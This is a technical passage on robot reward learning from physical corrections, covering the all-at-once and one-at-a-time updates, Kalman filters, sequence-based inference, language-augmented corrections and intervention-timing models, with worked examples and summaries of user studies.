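Calculating Q for every candidate θ is also too slow. The robot therefore translates the push into an *intended trajectory*, ξ_h, which is the path it supposes the person would like it to follow:

ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U_h

The planned path ξ_r is a list of positions, or waypoints. U_h is a list of the same length, with the push at the current moment and zeros everywhere else. The number μ sets how far a given force moves the path, and the matrix A determines how the change spreads to neighbouring waypoints.

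Suppose the path has five waypoints, with the first and last fixed, and the push moves the middle one down by ten centimetres. If A is the identity matrix, only the middle waypoint moves, which leaves a sudden dip in the path. Losey and colleagues instead use a matrix that links each waypoint to those before and after it. For the three waypoints that can move, one such matrix is

| | Second waypoint | Third waypoint | Fourth waypoint |
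|---|---|---|---|
| Second waypoint | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Third waypoint | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Fourth waypoint | 0 | −1 | 2 |

The middle column of its inverse is (0.5, 1, 0.5), so the waypoints on either side move down by five centimetres. The resulting path is the closest to the original, measured by the difference in their velocities, of all paths that have the same ends and pass through the new position.

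The shape of the bend depends on the choice of distance. In 2017, Bajcsy and colleagues used one based on acceleration, which makes the bend smoother. In *Movement Primitives via Optimization* (2015), Dragan, Muelling and colleagues studied the same choice for robots that adapt a demonstrated movement to new end points. They found that a suitable distance can make the adapted movement significantly more accurate, and that a robot can learn from the user how to adapt. In the work on pushes, by contrast, the designers chose the distance.

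The intended trajectory is therefore partly the designer's guess, because the owner pushed the mug at one moment and the matrix supplied the rest of the path. If the owner only wanted the mug to pass under a shelf, the bend is too wide and the robot learns from a path the owner did not intend.

### From the intended path to new weights

The robot can now ask how likely the intended path is under each θ. The model assumes that the person prefers paths with a high reward but also wants to stay close to the planned path, because larger changes take more effort:

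P(ξ_h | ξ_r; θ) = exp(R(ξ_h; θ) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²) / ∫ exp(R(ξ; θ) − λ‖ξ − ξ_r‖²) dξ

The integral runs over every path the person could have wanted. *Laplace's method* avoids calculating it by replacing the function inside with a bell-shaped curve, whose integral has a simple formula. Bajcsy and colleagues centre the curve on the planned path. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the likelihood becomes

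ln P(ξ_h | ξ_r; θ) ≈ θ · (Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²

This approximation is least accurate in the cases that matter most. The curve peaks at the planned path only if that path is the best under the θ being tested, but the person pushed because the path was not the best.

The approximate log-likelihood is also linear in θ. If some weights make the corrected path look better than the planned one, multiplying those weights by ten also multiplies the log-likelihood by ten, and larger weights keep increasing it without limit. Under the exact formula, a gentle push counts against very large weights, because someone who cared ten times as much about height would probably have pushed the mug further down. The formula's integral includes all the lower paths the person passed over, while the approximation compares the corrected path only with the planned one.

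Only the prior limits the size of the estimate. Bajcsy and colleagues use a bell curve centred on the robot's initial estimate, θ̂⁰, with variance α. The most probable θ after a series of pushes is then the one that maximises

Σ θ · (Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)) − ‖θ − θ̂⁰‖² / (2α), summing over the pushes so far

The first part rewards weights that separate the corrected paths from the planned ones, and the second penalises weights that are far from the starting point. Setting the derivative with respect to θ to zero gives

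θ̂ = θ̂⁰ + α Σ (Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

The robot does not need to store past pushes, because each new one simply adds another term:

θ̂ ← θ̂ + α(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

Losey and colleagues call this the *all-at-once* update because it changes the weight of every feature that the push changed. A feature's weight goes up if the intended path has more of that feature than the planned path, and down if it has less.

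The variance of the prior is now the learning rate, and it stays constant, so after a hundred corrections the robot still changes its weights as much for a given difference in features as it did at the beginning. The robot also updates at every time step during a push, so a long push counts as many observations. This follows from the assumption that the pushes are independent once θ is known. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) drops that assumption and learns from the whole sequence of corrections.

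### A worked example

Suppose the robot tracks how close the mug is to the table (Φ₁) and how upright it is (Φ₂), with both totals scaled between 0 and 1. A third weight, on the length of the path, stays fixed. The robot starts with θ̂ = (0, 0), so its first plan minimizes only path length. The learning rate α is 0.5.

| | Closeness to table | Uprightness |
|---|---|---|
| Planned path, Φ(ξ_r) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
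| Intended path, Φ(ξ_h) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Difference | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| New weights, after multiplying by 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.05 |

If we leave out path length, both paths scored zero before the push, and now the planned path scores 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.015 and the intended path scores 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.10.

The next table shows how the prior stops the weights from growing. Each row is a possible θ in the direction of the push. With α = 0.5, the penalty is the squared length of θ.

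| Candidate θ | Fit to the push | Penalty from the prior | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, −0.025) | 0.0425 | 0.0106 | 0.0319 |
| (0.2, −0.05) | 0.0850 | 0.0425 | 0.0425 |
| (0.4, −0.1) | 0.1700 | 0.1700 | 0 |
| (4, −1) | 1.7 | 17 | −15.3 |

The fit keeps improving down the table, but the penalty grows faster, and the total is highest at (0.2, −0.05). With α = 1 the answer would have been (0.4, −0.1). So the strength of the inferred preference depends on α, which the designer chose before anyone touched the arm.

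This matters because the weight on path length is fixed. If the weight on closeness is small in comparison, the arm takes a nearly straight path and the owner has to push again. If it is too large, the arm makes a long detour to stay near the table.

The robot has also inferred that the owner slightly prefers a tilted mug, though the owner may have tipped it by accident. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, describe the same ambiguity when someone drags an arm away from a laptop. The drag also moves the arm away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and the person could have intended any of these effects. Losey and colleagues also developed a version that updates only one feature at a time.

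### Replanning during the task

The robot uses its new weights to search again for the path with the highest reward, then starts to follow it. In the example, the new path runs closer to the table, even in places where the owner never touched the arm. If the owner pushes again, the robot repeats the process from the new path.

Losey and colleagues replan the whole path from start to goal, including the part the arm has already covered. Planning only from the arm's current position would save time, but the planned path would then always begin wherever the person had pushed the arm, so the arm would never resist. People could not feel what the robot was planning, so they would not know whether to correct it again.

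Replanning is also the slowest part of the method. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Learning the Correct Robot Trajectory in Real-Time from Physical Human Interactions*, report that it limits the approach to simple tasks with a few features, since finding the best path in more complex settings takes more than a second. Their alternative does not use a reward function. The designer describes the path with a few adjustable numbers, such as its waypoints or its goal, and each push changes these numbers directly in less than a millisecond. At best, this alternative performed as well as offline replanning. When the designer's description of the path was badly wrong, methods that did not learn eventually did better.

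### Coactive learning and maximum margin planning

Researchers had already reached nearly the same update by other routes. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, study systems whose users improve on what they receive without making it perfect. A search engine returns pages A, B, C and D in that order, and the user clicks on B and D. The user would apparently have preferred the order B, D, A, C, though some other order may be better still. Their algorithm, the *Preference Perceptron*, adds the features of the improved result to the weights and subtracts the features of the original:

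θ ← θ + Φ(improved result) − Φ(original result)

Apart from the learning rate, this is the same as the all-at-once update when the intended trajectory is the robot's path with one waypoint corrected. Shivaswamy and Joachims call their approach *coactive learning*. It assumes that people's corrections usually make things better, but not that they are the best possible. They tested this assumption for web searches with 16 students, who each answered ten questions using Google. The order of results implied by the students' clicks was better than the original in about 60% of cases and worse in about 10%. In almost all the rest, the clicks implied no change. Moving a seven-jointed arm is a different skill, so these figures do not show how often a push is an improvement.

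Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove a guarantee. Suppose every correction closes at least a fraction κ of the gap between the system's result and the best one. After T rounds, the average loss compared with always giving the best result is at most

2L‖θ*‖ / (κ√T)

where θ* is the user's true weights and L is the greatest possible length of the feature vector. Extra terms cover corrections that fall short of κ. The bound falls slowly, since halving it takes four times as many rounds, and no algorithm can improve on this rate in general.

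The guarantee is of little practical use to someone who wants to push a robot arm only twice. The loss can never exceed 2L‖θ*‖, so the bound adds no information until T is greater than 1/κ². That takes more than four corrections if each closes half the gap, and more than a hundred if each closes a tenth of it.

*Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) applied coactive learning to robot arms and proved a similar bound for corrections that help only on average. The arm applied each correction only on its next attempt.

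Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, wanted outdoor robots to plan routes as an expert would. Their method looks for weights under which the expert's route beats every other route, and it requires a larger margin over routes that differ more from the expert's. After an example that followed roads, it planned road routes in a new part of the map, and after one that kept out of sight, it planned hidden routes there. For a single example, the update has the form

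θ ← θ + α(Φ(expert's route) − Φ(rival route)) − αcθ

The rival is the route that scores best under the current weights plus a bonus for differing from the expert's route. Without the bonus, the rival is the robot's own planned route. If the intended trajectory is also used as the expert's route, the bracket is the same as in the all-at-once update. The last term, where c is a positive constant, shrinks the weights a little at every step. The rule for pushes has no such term. Ratliff and colleagues also describe an online version in which the robot plans a route, sees a correction and moves on to the next problem.

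The update was therefore not the main novelty of the work on pushes. Bajcsy and colleagues derived it from a definition of the ideal response, so one can see what the robot loses at each step of the derivation.

Later work still treats a correction as an improvement but drops some of the approximations. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from 120 people to learn which states a person values. The method assumes that each corrected path is better than the one it replaced, but not that it is the best path. Once the corrected path has a clearly higher value, widening the gap barely increases the likelihood. The learned values predicted the person's intended goal particularly well.

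### Restoring the uncertainty

Losey and O'Malley's 2018 paper shows how to recover some of what a single estimate leaves out. It uses a *Kalman filter*, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. The update becomes

θ̂ ← θ̂ + K(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

where K is now a matrix, the Kalman gain, instead of the arm's stiffness. It replaces the constant learning rate and depends on how uncertain the robot is about each weight. A push has more effect on weights the robot knows little about and less on those it has already learned well.

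A robot that tracks its uncertainty can also use it when planning. While someone is available to correct it, the robot can choose a starting position that takes it near the table, because its estimate for the table is the least certain. Once the person has left, it can plan cautiously by considering its best estimate and the weights one standard deviation away in each direction, then planning for the least favourable of them. In the coffee example, it would stay away from the table until it had better evidence.

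Losey and O'Malley tested the filter with a simulated user and 48 arrangements of the laptop, the table and the arm's starting position. The filter assumes that people aim for the best path and miss it by random errors, which is a stronger assumption than that their corrections improve the path. The simulated user violated this assumption by moving only the waypoint furthest from where it should have been. The robot with the filter still learned faster than one that used a single learning rate for all the weights, matched at each step to the filter's average gain. Choosing the arrangement helped most when the robot already had good information about one weight and little about the other. No people took part, so the test does not show how well the filter works with pushes from real people.

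### Simulations of the fast method

Losey and colleagues used simulations to measure how much some of the approximations worsened the results. A point-shaped robot carried a cup across a two-dimensional world. It first moved in a straight line because its initial model of the person's preferences gave weight only to path length. The simulated person wanted the cup closer to the table and intervened whenever the robot strayed too far from the preferred path.

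The researchers compared the fast method with a fuller solution that kept a probability for each value of θ and planned with policies. To make the fuller solution computable, they allowed θ only two values, 0 and 1, and gave the correct value, 1, a starting probability of 0.1. The fuller solution learned faster and needed one fewer correction. When the simulated person chose pushes exactly as the model assumes, the normalized regret, a measure of the reward the robot lost, was 0.55 for the fuller solution and 0.62 for the fast method. Losey and colleagues call this difference negligible compared with the much larger regret under impedance control.

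The fuller solution did not completely solve the original problem, though. It also separated estimation from control, so the comparison does not show what the robot loses by never acting to gather information. The task is also an easy test of keeping a single estimate, because it has only one unknown weight with two possible values.

Another simulation tested whether learning weights is better than changing only the path. The person wanted the cup kept away from a laptop. One robot adopted the intended trajectory as its new plan, and the other used it to update the weights and then replanned. Each correction to the first robot changed only part of its path, so the person had to build up the detour push by push. The second robot learned to avoid the laptop after four corrections and then followed the preferred path by itself. The person made fewer corrections and exerted less effort with the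 robot that learned. The reward function in this simulation already included a feature for the laptop.

### The first user study

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, aged 18 to 34. All had technical backgrounds, and none had used the robot before. Each worked with a seven-jointed arm that carried a cup for about 15 seconds. In one task the arm tilted the cup, in another it carried it too high above the table, and in the third it moved it over a laptop. The participants had to correct the arm by hand.

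Each participant used two versions of the arm, and the researchers varied the order. One updated its weights and replanned after each push, while the other used impedance control alone and always returned to its original path. After a practice task, participants tried each of the three tasks twice with each version, for 120 attempts in all.

With the learning arm, participants used significantly less force and spent less time pushing. The arm's movement was also significantly closer to the desired one, as measured by the feature that needed correcting. In a survey afterwards, participants rated both versions on seven-point scales, where higher is better:

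| What participants rated | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| The robot understood how they wanted the task done | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| The robot needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| The robot worked with them | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Its responses were easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| Its responses were not surprising | 3.10 | 3.70 |

The differences in the first three rows are large and statistically significant. Part of the gap in understanding comes from the comparison itself, because the understanding scale included the statement "The robot learned from my corrections" and the impedance-controlled arm could not learn.

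The learning arm was not significantly more predictable. One participant said that after a hard enough push it would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode" and then do the task correctly. Impedance control is easy to understand by feel, because the arm gives way when pushed and then comes back. A change in the learning arm's weights can alter the whole remaining path, and the person finds out only by watching or feeling where the arm goes next. Participants did slightly better on their second attempt with impedance control but not with the learning arm, which may mean impedance control is easier to get used to.

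In each task the robot had only one weight to learn, and the researchers had given it the relevant feature. The study therefore could not show whether the all-at-once update learns the wrong thing when a push changes several features. The performance measure would also have missed any harm to features other than the one that needed correcting.

The experimenters also chose the objective that participants taught the robot, because they could not observe what each person privately wanted. They showed everyone the robot's original path and the path it should follow, and asked them to move it onto the second path with as little pushing as possible. The results show that the arm can recover a preference from the pushes of someone who has just seen exactly what it should do. An owner at home has no such path to copy, and may not know how low the mug should be until the arm has carried it past.

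## Working out which part of a correction was intended

The push in the earlier example changed the weights to (0.2, −0.05), so the robot also learned that the owner likes the mug a little tilted. If the owner tipped the mug by accident, this is *unintended learning*, a change in the weights caused by a part of the correction the person did not intend.

The arm is then more likely to tilt the mug for the rest of the task, and the owner has to push again to correct this. Cancelling a weight of −0.05 takes a push that makes the mug 0.1 more upright without changing its height, and that push can also have unintended effects.

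### Updating one feature at a time

Losey and colleagues assume that the person means to change only one feature at any given moment, and the robot has to work out which one. The planned path is the best path under the current weights, so a change in one weight would change the best path and its feature totals. For weight i, the direction of that change is

J_i = ∂Φ(ξ_r) / ∂θ̂_i

Someone who wanted to change only this weight, and who corrected the arm perfectly, would change the features in exactly this direction. Real people only come close. If ΔΦ stands for the observed change in features, Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r), the model assumes that

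P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp(|J_i · ΔΦ|)

The absolute value is there because the person may want either more or less of the feature. The robot picks the feature that makes the observed change most probable.

Calculating J_i during a push takes too long, because the robot would have to find out how its best path changes with every weight. Losey and colleagues therefore assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature. J_i becomes a list of zeros with a one in position i, and J_i · ΔΦ is simply the change in feature i. The most probable feature is then the one that changed most, and the robot updates only that weight:

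θ̂_i ← θ̂_i + αΔΦ_i, for the feature i with the largest |ΔΦ_i|

In the example, closeness to the table changed by 0.4 and uprightness by 0.1. With α = 0.5, the new weights are (0.2, 0), and the robot ignores the tilt. It applies the rule again at every time step, so the owner can still correct the height first and the tilt a moment later.

The rule gives the wrong answer when the accident is larger than the intended change. If a push changes the features by (0.1, −0.3) and the owner meant only the first change, the weights become (0, −0.15) and the robot learns only the accident. The rule can also fail when features depend on each other. If the arm can only follow a low path by tipping its wrist, an owner who wants the mug lower will also tilt it a lot. The full J_i would account for this, but the robot may treat the tilt as the purpose under the simplified rule. Ten centimetres and ten degrees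 can't be compared directly, so Losey and colleagues normalise the features to be equally sensitive.

### Tests with simulated and real people

Losey and colleagues first tested the rule on a simulated robot carrying coffee. The simulated person wanted the cup closer to the table and did not care how far it was from their own body. When this person corrected the robot perfectly, the all-at-once and one-at-a-time rules gave the same result. The researchers then added random errors to the person's corrections and a tendency to pull the robot towards their body. Under the all-at-once rule, the robot learned early on to stay close to the person, and the person spent the second half of the task undoing this. Over 100 simulations, the person corrected the robot on an average of 5.24 time steps under the all-at-once rule and 3.56 under the one-at-a-time rule.

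Twelve people aged 18 to 30, all but one with a technical background, then tried both rules on a real robot arm with seven joints. The arm took a cup from the participant and put it down on a table. In one task, its only error was carrying the cup too high, while in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. Each participant did both tasks with both rules. The researchers showed participants the path to teach and explained how each rule worked, but did not tell them to correct one thing at a time.

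The table compares the one-at-a-time rule with the all-at-once rule. The height and angle are those of the path the robot would plan with its final weights.

| Measure | Only the height was wrong | Height and angle were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and true weights | No significant difference | Better |
| Cup angle | Better | Better |
| Height above the table | Worse | Better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |

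When both features were wrong, the one-at-a-time rule was clearly better. When only the height was wrong, the rule protected the cup angle, which was already right, but the robot learned the height less accurately. The study did not establish why, but some pushes meant to lower the cup may have turned it more than they lowered it, causing the rule to ignore the change in height.

Participants thought the one-at-a-time robot learned what they intended better and needed less undoing, but they knew which rule was in use, which may have influenced their ratings. Although the robot had saved effort in simulation, participants did not spend less time or force correcting it. The paths the arm followed were about equally good overall. The final weights were better, which matters if the robot uses them again.

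Losey and colleagues suggest that the rule becomes more useful as the teaching task becomes more complex, and they expect most real tasks to need corrections to several features. But two tasks are little evidence for a trend. The rule also did worse on the feature that needed correcting when the arm was already doing almost everything right, as an owner's arm might be.

### Learning less about what the robot already knows

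The Kalman filter from Losey and O'Malley can also limit unintended learning, because a push has little effect on weights the robot already knows well. For a single weight, the gain is

K = (P + M)H / (H²(P + M) + N)

P is the variance of the robot's current estimate. M allows for drift in what the person wants between corrections, and N measures how imprecisely people correct. H is the derivative of the best path's feature total with respect to the weight. J_i is the same kind of derivative, but the one-at-a-time rule replaces it with zeros and ones.

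Suppose H = 1, N = 1 and M = 0. The robot's estimate of how close to the table the owner wants the mug is very uncertain, so P = 1 for that weight and K = 0.5. Earlier corrections have made its estimate for uprightness much more certain, so P = 0.01 for that weight and K is about 0.01. The push from the example changes the first weight by 0.2 and the second by −0.001. This is almost the result of the one-at-a-time rule, reached without guessing which feature the owner meant.

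If the robot knows equally little about both weights, K is 0.5 for both and it learns the whole accidental tilt. It also becomes more confident about the tilt. The variance after a correction is

(1 − KH)(P + M)

which falls from 1 to 0.5 for both weights. This formula does not include the correction itself, so the robot becomes more certain about uprightness even if the owner never thought about it. After several careless pushes, the robot could be both wrong and confident.

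The filter's assumption that errors are random also fails for someone who always pulls the arm towards their body, and that person's errors will not cancel out over more pushes. The filter's good results in simulation do not show how it would handle a consistent accidental change.

A robot with accurate estimates of its uncertainty can ask for help where it needs it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a study in which a real robot arm named the feature it was unsure about before asking for demonstrations. The researchers made sure that it always named the right feature. A robot that had become confident about the tilt because of careless pushes would not ask about it.

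### Reading several corrections together

A person who can fix only one thing at a time sometimes makes another worse on purpose. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* gives the example of two robot arms carrying a full bag of groceries to the wrong part of a table. The person wants to redirect the bag without squeezing or stretching it, but can push only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm distorts the bag, and pushing the second restores its shape. If the robot treats the pushes as independent, it takes the first as evidence that the bag's shape does not matter. The one-at-a-time rule would not necessarily help, since the bag's shape may be what the first push changes most.

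The paper's method scores the whole sequence under each candidate θ. If ξ_k is the path after the k-th of K corrections and u_k is the force of that correction, the score is

D(θ) = Σ δ^(K−k) R(ξ_k; θ) − λ Σ ‖u_k‖²

The first sum rewards the final path and, to a lesser extent set by δ, the earlier paths. A small δ represents a person who will accept a worse path now for a better one later. When δ is near 1, the earlier paths count almost as much as the last. The second sum penalises effort, so a θ under which some of the pushes were unnecessary becomes less likely.

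The robot then compares this score with D*(θ), the highest score the person could have achieved with the same number of corrections:

P(ξ_1, …, ξ_K | θ) ≈ exp(D(θ) − D*(θ))

This comparison explains the first push. Someone who cares about the bag's shape still has to distort it briefly, so even the best sequence includes that loss. The loss lowers D and D* by similar amounts, so it is only weak evidence against the θ that puts weight on protecting the bag. Finding D* requires a search over when and how the person could have pushed. The robot does this search beforehand for a limited set of candidate weights, then updates their probabilities as the person pushes.

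Nine people tested the method with two real robot arms, giving five sequences of corrections each. The robot had to choose among three candidate reward functions, so guessing would be right a third of the time. It chose correctly in 82% of cases when it interpreted the corrections in a sequence together, 31% when it treated each push as independent, and 53% when it waited until the end and used only the final path. In a separate browser task with 15 people, using only the final path worked about as well as using the sequence with one simulated robot, but much worse with two that had to stay in formation.

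The independent reading therefore did no better than guessing in a task designed to need several linked pushes. But choosing among three known reward functions is much easier than estimating continuous weights. The method also assumes that the person is working towards a good final result with little wasted effort. If the owner of the groceries stops to answer the phone after the first push, the sequence ends with a distorted bag, and the robot may conclude that this was acceptable.

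### Making the update less sensitive to imprecise pushes

A push can also be too strong. In an example from *StROL* (Mehta, Meng and colleagues, 2023), a person pushes a robot arm away from a pitcher too hard. The robot then alternates between avoiding the pitcher and approaching it, and the person has to keep intervening. Mehta and colleagues treat the robot's estimate as a system that should settle at the person's true weights, θ*, and ask which pushes move the estimate closer to θ*.

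Write e = θ* − θ̂ for the error and g for the direction in which a push changes the estimate. The error shrinks if

α²‖g‖² − 2α(e · g) < 0

The first term penalises long steps, and the second measures how well the update points towards the true weights. Suppose the true weights are (0.5, 0) and the owner makes the push from the example, with g = (0.4, −0.1) and α = 0.5. Starting from (0, 0), the left side is −0.16, so the push moves the estimate closer to the true weights despite the accidental tilt. If the estimate has already reached (0.4, 0), the same push takes it to (0.6, −0.05). The left side is then +0.0025, so the estimate ends up slightly further from the true weights.

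The robot cannot check this condition during a task, because it does not know θ*. Mehta and colleagues instead train a neural network beforehand to add a term to the ordinary update. They draw possible values of θ* from a prior, simulate the imprecise pushes that people with those weights might make, and train the network to make the left side of the inequality as negative as possible. The added term can never be larger than the original update.

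What the robot learns from a push depends heavily on the prior. In one example, people either want the arm to avoid a laptop or do not mind it passing over it. Under the original rule, two similar pushes could lead to opposite conclusions. After training, the robot learns to avoid the laptop from a whole range of nearby pushes, and to ignore it from the opposite range. The robot therefore tends to interpret an imprecise push as expressing one of the preferences the designer expected.

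In simulations of 100 people correcting a robot arm, the method lost less reward than the all-at-once and one-at-a-time rules when people behaved as they had in training or more noisily. When the prior was wrong, it did about as well as the other rules. Twelve people then taught a real robot arm three tasks involving a cup, a plate and a pitcher. With the method, they spent less time correcting the arm than with the one-at-a-time rule, and the arm learned more accurately. With the one-at-a-time rule, some people corrected the arm for a long time without success, and others gave up after a few pushes.

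The designers had built the preferences for two of the three tasks into the prior, while the one-at-a-time rule had no such prior. The study therefore shows the value of good advance information as well as of the stability condition. Mehta and colleagues also warn that a correction term without a limit could stop people from teaching the robot anything outside the prior. An owner with unusual tastes would be worse off with such a robot than with one that learned slowly.

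### Adding a spoken explanation

The owner could also say what the push is for. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combine a push with words spoken at the same time. A language model receives the words, the changes in the features and the robot's current weights. It first marks which features the words are about. Then it suggests a change s_i for each weight and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. The robot combines these with the push:

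θ̂_i ← θ̂_i + (σ_i²ΔΦ_i + s_i) / (Λ_iσ_i² + 1)

Here σ_i² is the variance of the suggested change, which is small when the language model is confident. Λ_i measures how strongly the robot keeps a feature's weight near its old value. It is about 1/α for features that the words concern, so their weights can move freely, and very large for the others, whose weights normally barely change.

Suppose the owner pushes the mug as before and says "lower". The language model marks only closeness to the table and suggests raising its weight by 0.3. With α = 0.5, Λ is 2, and the result depends on the model's confidence:

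| Confidence | Variance σ² | Change in the closeness weight |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Very large | 0.4 / 2 = 0.20 |
| 0.5 | About 1 | (0.4 + 0.3) / 3 ≈ 0.23 |
| Near 1 | Near 0 | 0.30 |

At low confidence the robot learns from the push alone, and at high confidence it follows the words. The weight on uprightness hardly changes in the first two rows, because nobody mentioned the tilt.

Abi Nader and colleagues measured the error between the learned and true weights after scaling both to the same length. In a simulated arm task, the error fell from 0.102 with pushes alone to 0.044 with pushes and words. They also simulated a car whose driver wanted it to keep away from traffic cones:

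| Driving scene | Push only | Push, with words used only to mark features | Push and words combined | Reduction from push only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 70% |
| Cone and puddle | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Three lanes, with another car | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 23% |
| Four lanes, with several cars | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 35% |

The paper's headline claim of a reduction of more than 70% therefore holds only for the simpler driving scenes. Still, adding even a vague phrase, "Be careful", to the pushes lowered the average error from 0.51 to 0.28.

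Marking the relevant features is the part of the method most like the one-at-a-time rule, and by itself it helped much less. In the arm task it only reduced the error from 0.102 to 0.100. Most of the improvement there came from letting the language model suggest the size and direction of the weight changes. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) proposes instead that language specify the features and demonstrations set their weights. The simulation results support giving language a larger role, but every phrase used in the simulations matched a feature the robot already had.

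In simulation, updating from the words alone worked about as well as combining them with the physical correction. In a driving study with 15 non-experts, however, the combined method had a significantly lower error than either the words or the physical correction alone. Some participants gave instructions such as "move to the right lane", which did not correspond to any single feature. One said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle by mistake, and the combined method avoided the wrong inference that the steering alone would have produced. Participants also preferred the combined method, but did not find it significantly easier to use. The study did not include the one-at-a-time rule, so it does not show how much an explanation adds to a method that needs no words.

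The method assumes that the language model's suggestions are right on average and that its confidence reflects how reliable they are. Abi Nader and colleagues did not test this assumption directly. In their studies, recording, transcribing and interpreting one remark also took about three to six seconds, a large part of a 15-second movement with a cup.

### What each method assumes about the person

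| Method | Assumption about the person | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| All-at-once update | They meant every change they made | They tip the mug while lowering it |
| One-at-a-time update | They meant the largest change | They tip the mug further than they lower it |
| Kalman filter | Their errors average out to zero | They always pull the arm towards their body |
| Sequence of corrections | Their pushes form an efficient plan | They are interrupted or change their mind |
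| Stabilised update | Their preferences and errors resemble those in training | They want something the designer thought unlikely |
| Push with words | They can say what they want, and the language model understands it | They say nothing, or the model is confidently wrong |

The one-at-a-time rule needs fewer resources than the other remedies because it uses no training data, language model or list of likely preferences. The others use more information, and their advantage depends on that information being right. If an owner pushes the arm twice and says nothing, the sequence of pushes may reveal little, so a sensible prior could help a great deal.

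None of the methods that rely only on pushes can separate two features that always change together. Ngui and colleagues simulated a robot that had to avoid a laptop but not the cup beside it. When the evidence came from moving the robot, every model they tried learned to avoid the area around both objects. An owner could show which object matters by naming the laptop, or by moving the laptop without changing the arm's path.

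## What the timing of an intervention reveals

The methods described so far learn from how a push changes the robot's path and ignore how long the person watched before pushing. Suppose the arm sets off with the mug ten centimetres too high and its owner pushes it down at once. Another owner lets the arm carry the mug at that height for ten seconds and pushes it down by the same amount only when it nears a shelf. Both pushes can change the path in the same way, but the second owner was apparently content with the height until the mug came near the shelf.

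Leaving a robot alone is a choice not to step in, just as switching it off is a choice not to let it carry on. A robot that treats being left alone as evidence has much more to learn from, because people leave it alone most of the time, but it also needs a model of why they do so.

### Behaviour that is good enough

*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) assumes that a person leaves the robot alone while they find its behaviour good enough, even if they would have acted differently. As soon as it stops being good enough, they take over and steer the robot back.

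The method learns a cost Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and the robot takes the action with the lowest cost. With the threshold for good enough set at zero, each takeover gives three constraints:

- Q(s, a) ≤ 0 for what the robot did while the person left it alone.
- Q(s, a) > 0 for what the robot did just before the takeover.
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for what the person did after taking over, where a′ is any other action.

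The designer decides how many steps count as "just before" an intervention. Spencer and colleagues used the last 15, about three metres of driving, because their robot car planned that far ahead.

The first constraint requires only that the cost stay below the threshold, so it doesn't rank acceptable actions. If the owner of the coffee arm tolerates any height under 30 centimetres, the robot learns the limit but not the height the owner likes best. The limit contains less information than a full reward function, but the robot can learn it from less evidence.

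Spencer and colleagues tested expert intervention learning on a one-tenth-scale car learning to take a sharp right turn. They compared it with HG-DAgger, which learns only from what people do after they take over, while expert intervention learning also learns from when they leave the car alone. HG-DAgger needed 223 samples of human control before it reliably avoided collisions, and expert intervention learning needed 311. But the HG-DAgger car kept weaving, because most of its examples were swerves back to safety. Its steering was about 60% jerkier than with expert intervention learning.

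The result depends on the supervisor. The person in this test was told to intervene as consistently as possible. In simulation, a supervisor who stepped in too readily kept the car from meeting varied situations, and one who hardly ever stepped in taught it very little. When a simulated supervisor judged similar-looking situations differently, the car's performance plateaued at a lower level.

### Stepping in as a comparison

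A person usually has to decide whether to step in before seeing what the robot does next. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) therefore models the decision as a comparison between what the person would do and what they expect the robot to do. In the paper's example, a robot moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. A person is more likely to intervene if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because the possible outcome is worse.

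If a_h is the action the person would take, the model is

P(steps in | s, a_h) = F(Q(s, a_h) − Q̄(s) − c)

Here Q is a value, so higher is better. Q̄(s) is the average value of the actions the person expects from the robot, and c is the effort of stepping in. F is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero.

Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the owner minds how high the mug is. If the owner minds, lowering the mug is worth 2 more than carrying on. If not, the two are worth the same. The table shows what the robot should conclude in three situations.

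| Situation | Chance of stepping in if the owner minds | Chance if the owner does not mind | Probability the owner minds, after no push | Probability the owner minds, after a push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing is easy (c = 1) | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Pushing is hard (c = 3) | 0.16 | 0.001 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Pushing is easy, but an owner who minds expects the arm to correct most of the error itself | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.66 |

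In the first row, the absence of a push is as informative as a push, but in the other two it is almost no evidence, because even an owner who minds would probably have done nothing. A robot that assumes the first row when the second applies will infer that a frail or busy owner likes whatever it does.

In practice the robot knows neither the values nor the person's expectations. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the person chooses actions Boltzmann-rationally, so the difference in value between two actions equals the difference in their log probabilities. They can then train two neural networks together, one for how the person would act and one for what the person expects of the robot. The first network becomes the robot's new policy, and the method needs no explicit reward function.

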